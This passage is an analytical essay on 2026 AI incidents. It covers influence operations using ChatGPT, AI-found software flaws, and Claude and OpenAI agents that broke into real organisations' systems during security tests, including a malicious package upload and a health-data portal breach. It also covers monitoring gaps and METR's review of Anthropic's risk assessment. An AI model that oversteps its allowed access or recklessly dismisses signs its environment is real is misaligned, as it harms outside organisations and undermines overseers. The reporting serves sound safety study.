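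In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, The Record, 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

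The same kind of text did better when it appeared to come from a research centre or a journalist than when it appeared as a stranger's comment. In ordinary life, a text needs an audience and a reason to be believed. Being able to produce text easily provides neither, although an AI could help create fake journalists. The persuasion trials mostly avoided this problem because researchers paid the participants to have a conversation.

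An official denial is a sign that a story has spread, but it doesn't show how many people believed it or acted on it. OpenAI could also see only what the operators did with its own service. A campaign that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no such record.

### Flaws found and flaws used

Reports of software flaws are also text, but they can lead more directly to action because a flaw can let someone into a computer. METR found that the number of known flaws had risen much faster than the number attackers had exploited. For cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much of the internet relies on, most of the additional reports in 2026 showed signs of AI involvement. For Firefox and Microsoft's products, AI received credit for only a small share of the increase. Counts of the more severe flaws generally grew more slowly.

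Programmers may be repairing flaws before anyone uses them, attackers may already have had more flaws than they needed, or exploited flaws may take longer to show up in the records. These figures are a reason not to treat each discovery as an attack, but we can't tell from them whether defenders will stay ahead.

### Break-ins during tests

When computers execute the text an AI writes, the AI can get into a system without a person reading that text first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had instructions to attack what they were told was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. As is standard for such tests, they were running without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its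 released models. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

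The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5, though it had deliberately given the model internet access. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

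Nine in 43 is about 21%. The rate in the July disclosure is far lower, at six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). The two rates are hard to compare because they describe different models, tasks and connections, and many of the 141,006 runs may never have had a working route to the internet. Neither rate applies to ordinary customer use, such as asking Claude to fix a spreadsheet.

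These cases are unusually close to an experiment in which only the model's access changes. A model that attacks a simulation and has no other connection affects nobody outside it, but the same model, with the same instructions and an internet connection, entered real systems. It didn't need to be more intelligent to do this, and nobody approved the individual steps.

OpenAI's models have also broken into outside systems. In July they attacked the platform of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government heard about it only in September.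 The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The harm from these break-ins seems to have been small, partly because of the agents' goals. A model looking for a test answer has little reason to stay in a system once it finds the answer or finds that it isn't there. The slow human reactions are more worrying. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company didn't identify it until August. An agent trying to spread or hide could do a lot in those seven months, since a copy in the earlier calculation needed only three days to make another.

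### Cases that never become incidents

The public knows about most of these break-ins because companies chose to disclose them, but a company can only disclose the cases it finds. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs with internet access, where one of the four incidents occurred. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. This second search relied on one AI to detect another's misconduct, and outsiders can't repeat it.

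An AI's actions on a computer are much easier to record than its influence on people. The computer can log each command an agent runs, but when a reader follows a chatbot's bad advice a week later, usually nobody traces the action back to the chatbot. Lists of incidents therefore probably understate what AI does through people, which is still how most of its physical effects happen.

In most of the known cases, people had also supplied the access, by accident or on purpose. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial exception because the agent got out of a test environment, but even that environment had a computer that executed the model's text. We can't tell from these cases whether a boxed AI could persuade someone to let it out, or whether an agent could keep its access after people tried to remove it.

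The lack of a disaster so far is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Sotos's survival formula also applies to a single danger, such as an AI disaster that is equally likely every year. Even if the yearly chance were 78%, two years would pass without a disaster about one time in twenty. For ten years, the corresponding yearly chance is 26%. There are good reasons, apart from this short record, to think the true chance has been far below these upper limits.

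Counting transcripts instead of years gives a much smaller number. If nothing worse than the four incidents happened in 481 million transcripts, the same calculation puts the chance at no more than about one in 160 million per transcript. Ten billion similar transcripts could still produce up to about 60 such events. The limit would also apply only to models and tasks like those in the search, and developers keep releasing stronger models and connecting them to more tools.

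METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

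If METR is right, the main protection in July was the limited capability of AI, which Anthropic and its competitors are working hard to increase. Someone would have to repeat the assessment for each more capable model, each time giving more weight to safeguards that METR already found inadequate.
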